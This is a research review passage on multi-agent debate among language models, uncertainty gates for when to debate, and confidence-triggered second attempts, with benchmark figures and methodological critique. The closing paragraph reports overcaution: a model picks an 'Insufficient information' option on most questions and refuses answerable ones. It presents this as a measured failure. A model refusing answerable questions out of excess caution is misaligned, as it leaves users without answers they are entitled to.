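*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested debate among models of different strength, using ten teams of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. It compared each team's majority answer before and after two rounds of debate. Every team answered 100 questions from each of CommonSenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K, in five repeated runs.

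Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and benchmark, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. The largest drop, from 40.0% to 28.0%, came when one Llama and two Mistral copies debated MMLU questions. On GSM8K, one Llama copy alone scored 76.4%, a vote of three copies scored 87.6%, and debate among the three lowered that to 84.2%.

Some mixed teams did improve. A team with one copy of each model, for example, rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU, but its strongest member, GPT-4o-mini, scored 82.6% alone.

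Debaters changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no teammate shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the models to maximise a payoff that they earned for each correct answer, but the debaters still abandoned right answers, and in many cases they abandoned more than before.

These results don't show whether the harm comes from the other debaters' arguments or from having a second round at all. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with two controls, using teams of ten identical copies over three rounds. In one control, each copy received reasoning about unrelated problems instead of its peers' reasoning. In the other, it saw only its own previous answer, which amounts to self-critique by ten separate copies. All three versions ended in a vote. GSM-Hard consists of school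 math problems with larger, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard consists of exam questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Model and benchmark | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
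| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate never beat isolated revision, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each copy had to read the output of nine others. The differences for Llama are too small to be conclusive. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, reasoning about other problems was more useful than reasoning about the problem being solved. Some of that benefit may come from arithmetic methods that carry over between problems, but the result still counts against debate.

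Debate made Qwen's debaters more accurate individually on GSM-Hard. They corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and changed 6.9% of their right answers to wrong ones. By the last round, the average debater was right 56.1% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the average isolated copy. Voting then added 2.7 points to the debaters' score and 7.0 to the isolated copies', so the isolated team finished ahead. Llama's debaters followed the same pattern on GSM-Hard. Debate made voting less useful because the debaters now tended to make the same mistakes. Agreement among the Qwen debaters was 83.5%, compared with 73.0% among the isolated copies. Limiting each debater to two peers hardly reduced the conformity.

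Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard, which looks like the strongest evidence against debate, may be partly due to the 350-token limit on answers. After debate on that benchmark, 70% of its debaters' right answers were no longer right. On MMLU-Hard, the same limit had made 82% of Ministral's debate answers unreadable because it ran out of room while discussing its peers, and the researchers raised the limit there to 1,024 tokens.

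Apart from GPT-4o-mini, the models in these two studies have seven or eight billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran a preliminary check with Qwen2.5-32B, which adopted the most common peer answer 95.4% of the time, more than any of the smaller models.

### Doubting an answer and finding a better one

To correct a mistake, a debater must reject the current answer and produce a right one. Nilayam and colleagues measure these steps separately. They count a "detection" whenever a model changes its answer, and record how often the new answer is wrong. They test five models, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4.1, in self-critique and in five-round debates between three copies of a model.

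Debaters changed their answers from 1.3% of the time, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard math problems, to 21.0%, for GPT-4.1 on AIME competition problems. In all 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method that had enough data, most of the new answers were wrong (53% to 94%).

The repair rate is the chance that a model changes a wrong answer multiplied by the chance that the new answer is right. Telling models to challenge each other more boldly can raise the first chance without raising the second. Gemini, by contrast, changed its answer less than 2% of the time on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, but nearly half of its new answers were right, and accuracy rose from 68.6% to 74.1%.

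Debate can raise accuracy even when most of the new answers are wrong. When GPT-4.1 debated AIME problems, 84% of its new answers were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Most of the answers it gave up were already wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. But Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 42% to 33%. Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of all changes were away from a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with that fall. Unreadable answers, which they don't count as changes, may explain part of it.

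"Detection" is also too strong a word for what was measured, because a model may change its answer through randomness or a fresh calculation without noticing an error. The copies ran at temperature zero, so they began with nearly identical answers. Debaters whose initial answers differ more would probably change them more often.

### Debates with something to check

The best result for debate comes from a task where each claim is easy to check. Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, asked models to find errors that researchers had planted in public data tables. One agent, the Generator, listed suspect cells. A second, the Critic, compared each claim with the table and either accepted it or asked for a revision, citing evidence. The two agents repeated this for up to three rounds.

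The researchers used F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged cells that contain errors) and recall (the share of errors that the system flags). On 100 tables, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.191 alone and 0.465 with debate. Precision rose from 28% to 69% and recall from 17% to 44%. A majority vote over five samples scored only 0.176.

Debate used about 28,600 tokens per table, roughly six times as many as one agent and more than twice as many as the vote. The comparison with voting is therefore unequal, but voting with five samples did no better than with three, so more samples would probably not have closed the gap. The samples tended to miss the same cells, and when one did spot an error, the others outvoted it.

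Parmar and colleagues also give a condition for when debate helps. Let A be the share of items that the Generator gets right, c the share that the Critic judges correctly, and s the chance that the Generator fixes an error once the Critic has found it. Debate helps if

(1 − A)cs > A(1 − c)

This is the same decomposition into repair and damage, with r = cs and h = 1 − c. It assumes that the Critic is equally accurate on right and wrong items, and that the Generator gives up a right answer whenever the Critic objects. For error detection, Parmar and colleagues put A at 0.19 and s near 1, since the Generator can fix a false alarm just by withdrawing it. The Critic would then have to be right more than 19% of the time. For writing a sequence of cleaning steps, they put A at 0.87 and s near 0.2, and the Critic would have to be right more than 97% of the time.

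The condition correctly predicted the direction of debate's effect on all nine types of task in the study. The paper rates the Critic's accuracy on each type only as high or low, which weakens this test. Still, debate did go badly on the writing task, where the share of steps that referred to real columns fell by 1.6 to 15.5 points across all four models, although none of the falls was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the transcripts the researchers examined, the Generator accepted 95% of an aggressive Critic's objections, and about half of the steps it added as a result had no basis in the data.

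Debate in text alone scored 74.3%, compared with 81.4% for one agent. Giving the Critic a tool to run code on the table removed this loss, and the score reached 86.7% when the Generator also had to ignore objections that cited no data. A single agent with the same tool and no Critic scored 80.1%. Claude seems to have needed both an outside check and permission to disagree with its critic.

The error-detection gain varies by model. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek R1 gained less than 0.08 in F1. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to gain 0.31, but mainly because its single-agent answers were often in an unreadable format. With stricter format instructions for the single agent, the gain shrank to 0.014. On 15 tables with at least 10,000 rows, Claude's gain fell to 0.10.

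Different instructions can help too, especially when the debaters are different models. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. Different models tend to miss different mistakes, and a judge who always sided with whichever model was right would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors.

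Ordinary debates captured little of this. Debaters trying to win misread the requirements and made overconfident claims, while those seeking agreement, as in Du's protocol, dropped disagreements that mattered. Chen and colleagues propose a collaborative version in which each debater must quote evidence, and a program checks the quotes for an exact match. Each debater must also look for weaknesses in its own case, concede the other's sound points and add what the other missed. A judge then decides.

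For GPT-4o-mini paired with Llama-3.1-70B, collaborative debate raised the average F2 score from 81.0 for the better model to 83.5. Debate that sought agreement scored 82.1, and competitive debate scored 62.1. Collaborative debate also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens. The gains are small, however, and F2 gives more weight to recall than F1 does, so it favors systems that flag many cases. In a single run with the same pair, F1 improved by only 1.4 points. When GPT-4o-mini was paired with the weaker Mistral-Small, the debate scored lower than GPT-4o-mini alone. On GSM8K, collaborative debate was no better than repeated sampling from one model.

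### Information and computation

There is also a theoretical objection to debate among copies that receive no new evidence. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) treats such a debate as a chain in which the evidence shapes the first answers and each round of answers shapes the next. By the data processing inequality, no step in such a chain can contain more information about the evidence than the step before it. Shin concludes that the debate can only preserve or lose its connection to the evidence.

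The theorem applies only if the evidence enters once, at the start, and each later round depends only on the round before. The debates of Choi, Wynn, Bertalanič and their colleagues don't meet this condition, because the debaters receive the question again in every round. A copy can then use something in the question that none of the first answers used. Parmar's Critic does this when it looks up a cell in the table. Shin excludes debates of this kind from the theorem, but suggests that the theorem applies more strongly to models that reason at length before answering. That doesn't follow if the question stays in the model's context throughout, as it normally does.

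Even where the theorem applies, it limits how much information an answer carries about the evidence, not how accurate the answer is. A yes-or-no verdict on a long document carries at most one bit of information about it but can still be correct. Shin recognises this distinction and does not claim that debate never improves accuracy. In one experiment on checking claims, debate kept 88% of the original accuracy while the score for support by the evidence fell by 43%, which matters to a reader who wants to check the reasoning.

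Further computation can find an answer even when it cannot add information. The product of two large primes determines both of them, so anyone who has the product already has all the information about its factors, in the sense used by the data processing inequality. Finding the factors may still take an enormous amount of computation, which the inequality does not take into account. Most math questions are like this, since the answer follows from the question and the model has only failed to derive it.

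Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten isolated copies of Qwen revise their answers to GSM-Hard problems, with no peers and no new evidence. At least one copy was right on 39.7% of the problems at first, and on 70.0% after one revision. By the third round the team's vote was right on 61.0%, so on at least 21% of the problems the team started with no right answer and ended up voting for one. Du's most striking cases, in which everyone starts wrong and the group ends up right, can therefore happen without debate. The first prompt had asked for no more than four lines of work, and the later rounds probably helped by giving the model more room to calculate. One copy with ten times the usual answer length matched or beat the debating team with a fraction of the computation.

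Questions of fact are different, because debate can't supply information the model lacks. If a date is neither in the prompt nor in anything the model learned, a single search would help more than any number of rounds of debate among ten copies of the model.

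## Debate only when the first answer looks uncertain

Debating every question can change right answers as well as wrong ones. One remedy is to ask a single model first and start a debate only if its answer looks uncertain. This almost certainly saves computation, but its effect on accuracy depends on which answers are flagged as uncertain.

### A gate for argument relations

Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tried this remedy on argument mining, which turns an essay into a map of its claims and reasons. Their system takes two marked passages from one paragraph and classifies whether the first supports the second, attacks it or does neither. The test set has 2,407 pairs from 80 student essays. About two thirds of the pairs are unrelated, and only 42 are attacks.

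A manager running on Gemini 2.5 Flash estimates a probability for each label. Two debaters on the same model are each randomly assigned one of the two most likely labels, and each defends its label over two turns. A judge running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the transcript and picks a label. It is instructed to choose "no relation" if neither debater supports its case with evidence from the text.

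In the same researchers' earlier *Multi-Agent Dialectical Refinement for Enhanced Argument Classification* (2026), the task was to label single passages, and every passage went to debate. In one example, the manager labelled the sentence "an apartment is more expensive", which sounds like a fact offered as evidence, as a premise. One debater pointed out that the sentences after it dispute it, which makes it a claim under discussion, and the judge agreed.

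On relations, debating all 2,407 pairs improved 249 of the manager's labels and worsened 236. The gated version keeps the manager's label without debate whenever that label's probability is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, only 332 pairs went to debate, which improved 84 labels and worsened 48. If these debates were the same as in the full run, the full run's debates on the remaining pairs improved 165 labels and worsened 188.

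| Manager's label stands above | Pairs debated | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0 | 0.562 | 0.656 |
| 0.50 | 168 (7%) | 0.571 | 0.664 |
| 0.60 | 286 (12%) | 0.583 | 0.670 |
| 0.70 | 332 (14%) | 0.585 | 0.672 |
| 0.75 | 1,160 (48%) | 0.571 | 0.680 |
| Debate on every pair | 2,407 (100%) | 0.561 | 0.664 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the three labels, so the 42 attacks count as much as all the unrelated pairs. Weighted F1 weights each label by how common it is. The best threshold depends on which measure is used, because moving from 0.70 to 0.75 lowered the F1 score for attacks and raised it for the rest. A single call to Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning had a weighted F1 of 0.684, above every debate setting, although its macro F1 was only 0.560.

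That small change in the threshold also sent 828 more pairs to debate. The manager probably gives the same few values, such as 0.75, again and again. If so, moving the threshold has little effect unless it crosses one of those values.

Baba and Chudziak also sort the debates by a "confidence margin", which they do not define. Below a margin of 0.6, debate improved 54 labels and worsened 41. Above 0.8, it changed 49 labels, 62% of them for the worse. They argue that the manager is usually right when it is confident, so one debater has to build a plausible case for an unlikely label, and the judge sometimes accepts it. This explanation is sensible, but if debate were equally likely to improve or worsen each of the 49 labels, a split at least that bad would still occur about 8% of the time.

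"Margin" can't have its usual meaning here, the gap between the two highest probabilities, if the counts come from the same debates. Every pair with a top probability of 0.70 or less would have a gap below 0.6, and those pairs alone had 84 improvements, more than the 54 reported for margins below 0.6. The bands are best read as a rough ordering from unsure to sure.

It is also unclear how much the debate contributed. The judge is a stronger model than the manager. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, given the judge's instructions, had a macro F1 of 0.578, close to the gated system's 0.585. A useful control would have had Gemini 2.5 Pro relabel the 332 uncertain pairs without reading any debate.

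### A threshold on average token probability

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler signal, the average probability that the model gave to the tokens in its answer. If that average is above a threshold, the first answer stands. Otherwise, two more agents answer the question, all three read one another's answers and confidence scores, and each revises its answer before a vote. A debated question therefore takes six model calls instead of one.

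Five models averaged 1.4 calls per question on 756 questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries. Each model either beat always-on debate or scored within a quarter of a point of it.

Some of the gain over a single answer can't have come from debate, though. On the 229 questions of StrategyQA, Llama-3.3-70B rose from 80.35% with a single answer to 82.53% with the gated system, a gain of five correct answers. The gated system averaged 1.07 calls per question, so only about three questions went to debate. The first answers must have differed between the two runs, perhaps because the prompts did. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gated system beat both a single answer and always-on debate by one question.

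### iMAD and the forced self-critique

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, object that models are often confident in wrong answers, so their gate is based on hesitation in the wording instead. In response to a single prompt, the model gives an answer with its reasoning, argues for a different answer even if the first seems correct, and then makes a final choice with a confidence score for each side.

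A program turns the question and the response into 41 numbers. Some count hedging words such as "maybe" or contrasting words such as "however". Others measure readability, grammatical complexity and stated confidence, or record whether the question begins with "why" or "how". A small neural network converts the 41 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Features of the forced self-critique had the most influence on this score. A score below 0.7 starts a debate in which one agent defends the first answer and another challenges it. After each round a judge decides whether to stop, and the debate lasts at most five rounds.

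The table gives results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets. For the "confidence threshold" column, Fan and colleagues ran Eo and colleagues' method themselves, with the threshold fixed at 0.8.

| Benchmark | One answer | Debate on every question | Confidence threshold | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% (653) | 81.9% (4,034) | 79.2% (1,161) | 82.0% (1,300) |
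| MMLU | 86.8% (764) | 89.5% (3,348) | 88.3% (901) | 89.2% (1,010) |
| GSM8K | 71.3% (618) | 76.4% (3,446) | 72.6% (812) | 84.8% (1,025) |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% (1,720) | 89.4% (6,777) | 87.0% (2,519) | 90.8% (2,893) |
| Average of all six | 81.1% (1,324) | 84.7% (5,701) | 82.3% (1,833) | 86.4% (2,053) |

iMAD used 57% to 70% fewer tokens than this form of debate. The 92% saving in the paper's abstract comes from a comparison with a much larger debate among five agents.

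Gemini's 13.5-point gain on GSM8K may not be typical. It started at 71.3%, below the 75.9% that GPT-3.5 reached in Huang's experiment, so some of the errors may come from the set-up, which capped outputs at 512 tokens. The gain on GSM8K was 6.1 points with GPT-5 nano and 3.4 points with Qwen 3.0.

According to the paper's breakdown of outcomes, the gate sent 21% to 66% of wrong answers to debate across the six benchmarks, but only 2% to 7% of right ones. It missed most of the errors on every benchmark except GSM8K. The few right answers it did send to debate were easily overturned. On GSM8K, debate overturned 20% of right answers when it ran on every question, but 90% of the right answers that the gate sent to it.

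### Three votes as a signal

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) compared three methods, each limited to 960 generated tokens per question. The first is a single answer of up to 960 tokens. The second is a vote among three answers of up to 320 tokens each. The third is a debate in which two agents each give an answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement before a moderator decides, with the seven calls sharing the 960 tokens.

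Voting and debate had the same limit but used different amounts of computation. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages, Llama 3.1 8B typically generated 26 tokens for a vote and 518 for a debate. It also read the passages seven times for a debate and three times for a vote. Any advantage for debate may therefore come partly from the extra computation.

Llama scored 39.7% on 300 MuSiQue questions with a single answer, 40.3% with the vote and 43.7% with debate. For Ministral 3 8B, the scores were 48.3%, 49.0% and 47.0%. Choosing the right method for each question would raise Llama to 57.7% and Ministral to 62.7%, about 14 points above the best single method. Part of that gain is out of reach, because even three attempts with the same method would succeed on somewhat different questions by chance.

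Hu and colleagues then tried to predict from the vote which questions should go to debate. Their signal is the entropy of the three votes,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of votes for each answer. H is 0 when all three votes agree, 0.92 when they split two to one, and 1.58 when all three differ. The gate starts a debate when H is above 1, so it fires only when no two votes agree.

This gate scored 45.0% with Llama, 1.3 points above always debating, and 50.7% with Ministral, 1.7 points above always voting. Neither gain is statistically significant. Classifiers that also used question and passage length did no better, perhaps because 300 questions are too few to train them.

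The published counts show why the gate captured so little of the 14 points. The table gives repair and damage rates calculated from those counts, treating the vote as the first answer.

| Model and votes | Wrong answers repaired by debate | Right answers broken by debate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all agree | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |
| Llama, two to one | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) |
| Llama, all differ | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
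| Ministral, all agree | 5 of 26 (19%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| Ministral, two to one | 8 of 52 (15%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Ministral, all differ | 14 of 75 (19%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |

Disagreement among the votes suggests that the answer is wrong. When Llama's votes all differed, 84% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% when the votes all agreed. But debate repaired wrong answers at about the same rate regardless of how much the votes agreed.

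This is why Hu and colleagues say the gate finds cases where debate is safe but not those where it is useful. When all the votes differed, debate turned only two of Llama's right answers wrong, mainly because Llama had only 12 right answers to lose. Ministral lost half of its 18 right answers in the same situation but still came out ahead, because it had 75 wrong answers that debate could correct. Of the 47 questions on which debate helped Llama, 31 had at least two matching votes, including 17 with unanimous votes, so the gate never sent those 31 to debate.

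To find the unanimous errors, the researchers asked Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong and then asked it to change or keep the answer. Llama proposed a new answer in all 127 unanimous cases, including the 66 where its original answer was right. It may have been giving way to the challenge, or the format of the prompt may have steered it towards "change". Either way, the probe couldn't separate wrong answers from right ones, because it gave the same result every time. iMAD uses a similar prompt, but its classifier relies on how the model argues instead of on its decision.

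### Predicting an error and predicting a benefit

A debate can correct an answer only if the answer is wrong, an agent proposes the right one, and the system then chooses it. Uncertainty is mostly evidence about the first condition. *When Debate Helps* (2026) focuses on the other two, and argues that debate improves on voting only if the agents produce a right answer and the final selection does more than count how many of them repeat it.

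*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of failure in LASE, a gated system in which other agents advise a leader. Some wrong answers have such high confidence that no debate starts. In tests on competition math, 14.5% of answers with a confidence of at least 0.99 were wrong. In other cases, the gate correctly predicts an error and starts a debate, and the critic finds a real flaw that the leader admits, but the leader still can't work out the right answer.

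Fan and colleagues tried training a gate directly on whether past debates had helped, but this produced a worse classifier. Debate had corrected only 6% to 9% of the training answers, so the classifier learned to start almost no debates. The labels were also noisy, since a second debate on the same question might end differently. They went back to labeling whether the first answer was right, which takes less compute because it requires no debates.

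iMAD is thus trained to predict errors, yet it seems to predict benefit very well. Debate repaired 86% to 100% of the wrong answers that its gate selected, compared with 41% to 67% of wrong answers in general. On OKVQA, a set of questions about pictures, the gate caught more than half of the errors that debate could fix and none of the larger number that it couldn't. Hesitant errors may simply be easier to fix, especially when the forced self-critique has already named the right alternative. But such a clean separation is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own point that a debate's outcome depends partly on chance, and it needs replication.

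A model's general accuracy on a task is an even weaker guide to whether debate will help. Across 100 data-cleaning tasks, Parmar and colleagues found that debate tended to do more harm where the single agent was already accurate, but the correlation was only −0.25, so accuracy accounts for about 6% of the variation in debate's effect.

### How the thresholds were chosen

Baba and Chudziak chose the 0.70 threshold by comparing results on the test pairs themselves, so the reported score is somewhat inflated. Thresholds of 0.60 and 0.65 gave almost the same macro F1, so 0.70 was not an isolated peak, although the score fell at 0.75. They tested only one collection of essays and did not check whether the lead over the best single model was statistically significant.

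Eo and colleagues chose a threshold from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 using a formula that rewards accuracy and skipped debates. They describe no separate set of questions for this choice, so they appear to have measured accuracy on the same questions on which they report results. In their StrategyQA test with Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the threshold by 0.1 reduced the score from 71.18% to 69.87%, which removed the whole gain over a single answer. In Fan and colleagues' tests, a fixed threshold of 0.8 improved on single answers by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 5.3 for iMAD.

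The three-vote gate leaves little room for tuning, because three votes can produce only three levels of entropy. But the pattern and the gate's score come from the same 300 questions, and Hu and colleagues report that score only on MuSiQue. The result would probably not carry over to every task. On GSM8K, Llama scored 83.3% with voting and 60.7% with debate.

iMAD has the best evidence of transfer between tasks. Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, and GQA, a set about images, and set its threshold on held-out validation data. They then tested it on six other benchmarks without further adjustment. Transfer between models is another matter, since they retrained the classifier and chose a new threshold for GPT-5 nano and again for Qwen 3.0.

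The confidence threshold hardly affected LASE's accuracy. When Yoa and colleagues raised it from 0.50 to 0.95 for GPT-4.1-mini, the share of questions going to debate rose from 21% to 43%, but accuracy stayed between 74.1% and 75.1%, compared with 73.0% for a single answer.

### What the gate adds and what is missing

The gate's most dependable benefit is that it saves computation. It also protects most right answers from being changed, which is enough to turn debate's roughly neutral net effect into a small gain. On its own, however, the gate decides only whether to debate, so an arithmetic slip and a misread question lead to the same debate.

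All these systems limit the number of rounds. LASE comes closest to using a recovery state. A critic attacks the leader's answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, a supporter offers hints, and after that an expert may step in. The process stops as soon as the leader's confidence is high enough. On 500 competition problems, this raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 80.0% to 87.2% and used 1,100 tokens per question. A vote among seven answers reached 86.4% and used 5,200 tokens per question.

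LASE uses the same confidence signal for its entry and exit tests, so a revision that is wrong but confident will pass. The other systems have no exit test, since the judge's ruling or the final vote becomes the answer. Agreement after a debate is a poor substitute for one. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) finds that one round of debate removes the disagreement that a later check could use, mostly because the debaters reconsider and see one another's labels, not because of the arguments. It also cites an experiment in which a model read whole debates and only 42.7% of its reversals of the majority were correct.

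None of these systems has a recovery state. If the debate ends in doubt, they do not restore the first answer, abstain or call a person. *TRACE* (2026), a design for auditable decisions by AI agents, includes more of these controls. It starts a debate only when a warning flag, the stakes and the remaining budget together justify one, and it treats the verdict as a proposal until it passes a separate check suited to the field.

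The potential benefit of an exit test and a fallback varies widely. In the argument-relations study, a perfect test that restored the manager's label after every bad change would have saved 48 labels, more than the gate's net gain of 36. For Llama on MuSiQue, a perfect test would have saved two answers, while the gate prevented debate on 31 questions where debate would have helped.

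## Token probabilities and stated confidence as triggers for a second attempt

When an answer is in doubt, a harness can ask the same model again, which takes less computation than a debate. The signal that triggers this second attempt may need almost no extra computation, because a language model already computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. These probabilities show how close each choice was. The harness can also have the model state its confidence as a percentage, but the evidence for token probabilities is much better.

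### Token entropy

Token entropy is the measure that Hu's gate applied to votes, calculated here from the probability p of each possible next token:

H = −Σ p ln p

It rises as the model spreads its probability more widely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model must choose one of four letters and gives A a probability of 0.70 and each other letter 0.10. The entropy is 0.70 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.10 × 2.303, or 0.94 nats. If A has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, the entropy falls to 0.17. Four equal probabilities give 1.39, the maximum for four options, and ten equal probabilities give 2.30.

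A simpler measure is the top probability, which is 0.70 in the first case. Entropy also reflects how the remaining probability is spread. If A and B each have 0.50, the entropy is 0.69, but if A has 0.50 and three other letters share the rest equally, it is 1.24. Neither number measures whether the answer is right, since a model can assign a false answer a probability near 1.

### Re-asking when the answer letter is uncertain

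In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) used entropy and top probability to decide which questions a model should answer again. The test used 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each. DeepSeek-v3.2, an open model with about 685 billion parameters, answered every question once at temperature zero, and a program read the probabilities of the ten letters. If the entropy was too high or the top probability too low, the model received the question again with its first output, a notice that this output had shown high entropy, and an instruction to discard the answer and start from first principles. The second answer replaced the first.

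Accuracy rose from 60.72% to 84.03%, and the gate sent back 61.06% of the questions for a second attempt. According to the published counts, it sent back 89% of wrong answers and 43% of right ones. The second pass corrected 2,912 (69%) of the wrong answers it received and made 107 (3.4%) of the right ones wrong.

With so little damage to prevent, the gate mainly saved computation. Re-asking every question gave 84.35% accuracy, 0.32 points higher than with the gate. (Sun's conclusion gives the difference as 0.10 points, but the abstract and the results table both give 84.35%.) Skipping the 4,685 confident answers therefore lost about 38 correct answers and saved about a fifth of all model calls. That loss may be mostly noise, because in ten runs with different thresholds the gate re-asked the same share of questions, yet accuracy varied from 84.04% to 84.25%.

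The gate still chose its questions well. A random gate that fired equally often would have gained about 14 points instead of 23.

The 23-point gain may not come from reconsidering an answer. If the model merely picked a letter in the first pass, the gain came from reasoning through the problem for the first time. Sun reports that both passes asked for an "answering process" as well as a letter, but does not print the first prompt. The first-pass scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek scored 14.4% in history and 16.3% in law, where guessing would give about 10%, then 74.5% and 66.3% in the second pass. The much smaller Llama-3-70B scored 56.9% and 39.9% with step-by-step reasoning, in reference results that Sun reprints.

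A lack of reasoning could explain those scores, but one control counts against it. When the model received the second-pass instruction without having made a first attempt, it scored below the 60.72% baseline, even though the instruction told it to think step by step. The program may instead have misread many of the outputs, as happened in the Qwen test that Chen, Qu and Wang examined. It is unclear whether the model reasoned in the first pass, so the 23 points are a poor estimate of how much a second pass adds.

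The entropy figures are doubtful too. For correct answers, their mean and spread match those of −ln(top probability) to six decimal places, which true entropy would not normally do. The program may have recorded −ln(top probability) instead, in which case the gate was just a threshold on the top probability. The reported re-asking rate also doesn't fit the stated thresholds of 0.8 nats and 0.6, but it does fit the 1.3 nats and 0.4 that Sun gives elsewhere for the same experiment.

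Three other models started with more plausible scores and gained much less. The detection and false-alarm rates in the table follow from the published accuracies.

| Model on MMLU-Pro | First answers | Re-asked | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 60.7% | 61.1% | 89% | 43% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Reasoner | 76.0% | 21.0% | 60% | 9% | 78.7% |
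| Qwen3 30B | 76.4% | 57.5% | 65% | 55% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.4% | 65.2% | 78% | 62% | 82.6% |

For the Qwen models, the gate was only slightly better than a random one. For the reasoning version of DeepSeek, the gate separated right answers from wrong ones well, but fewer than half of the flagged questions had right answers even after the second pass. On MMLU, an easier benchmark with four options per question, DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy rose from 91.13% to 91.18%.

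### Confidence over a whole solution

A multiple-choice answer has one obvious token at which to measure confidence, but a long solution has thousands of tokens. CoRefine, a system that Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) present in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, uses all of them. At each token, a program averages the log probabilities of the 20 most likely candidates and reverses the sign. The result is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 are then very unlikely. The program condenses the whole solution into 16 averages, which a small neural network uses to decide whether to accept the answer, have the model re-examine its reasoning or have it try a completely different method.

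The network uses the shape of the confidence curve because the level alone can mislead. DeepSeek-8B's wrong solutions began with slightly higher confidence than its right ones (16.66 against 16.61) but ended with lower confidence (15.51 against 17.00). Qwen3-32B's confidence fell during both right and wrong solutions, but it fell further in the wrong ones.

Jin and colleagues tested CoRefine with three models on four math competitions of 30 problems each. Compared with single answers, CoRefine solved about 14 more of the 120 problems with DeepSeek-8B, 12 more with Qwen3-32B and 15 more with PaCoRe-8B. These are net gains, and Jin and colleagues do not report how many right answers the extra attempts made wrong. CoRefine averaged 2.7 attempts per problem, and the often-quoted 190-fold saving compares this with a vote among 512 answers. A vote among 20 answers is a more useful comparison. With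 DeepSeek-8B, that vote averaged 85.3% accuracy, while CoRefine averaged 86.2% with about a quarter of the tokens.

On validation solutions, the network for DeepSeek-8B sent back about 63% of wrong answers and 3.5% of right ones for a second attempt. The network for Qwen3-32B sent back about 85% and 15%. These are good rates for a gate that uses no outside evidence, but they may be optimistic. The training solutions came from 30% of the problems in the same four competitions. Jin and colleagues say they kept the other 70% for evaluation, yet they report results on all 30 problems in each competition.

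CoRefine has several parts of a recovery state, including an entry test, two repair actions and a budget of 20 attempts. However, the same network decides when to enter and leave that state, and if the budget runs out, the system returns its latest answer. Jin and colleagues claim that the network never stops on a wrong answer, but base this on three worked examples. In their test of a branching version, the system stopped early on 111 problems and got 18 of them wrong.

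Adding "Insufficient information" as a fallback option on 205 biology questions lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 38.5% to 3.4%, because it usually chose that option. A version of the network with a fourth action could accept the refusal or ask again with the option removed. Accuracy recovered to 16.3% for Qwen3-32B and 23.4% for DeepSeek-8B. But random guessing among the four remaining options would score 25%, so the recovery does not show that the network can distinguish questions a model can't answer from those it refuses out of excessive caution.

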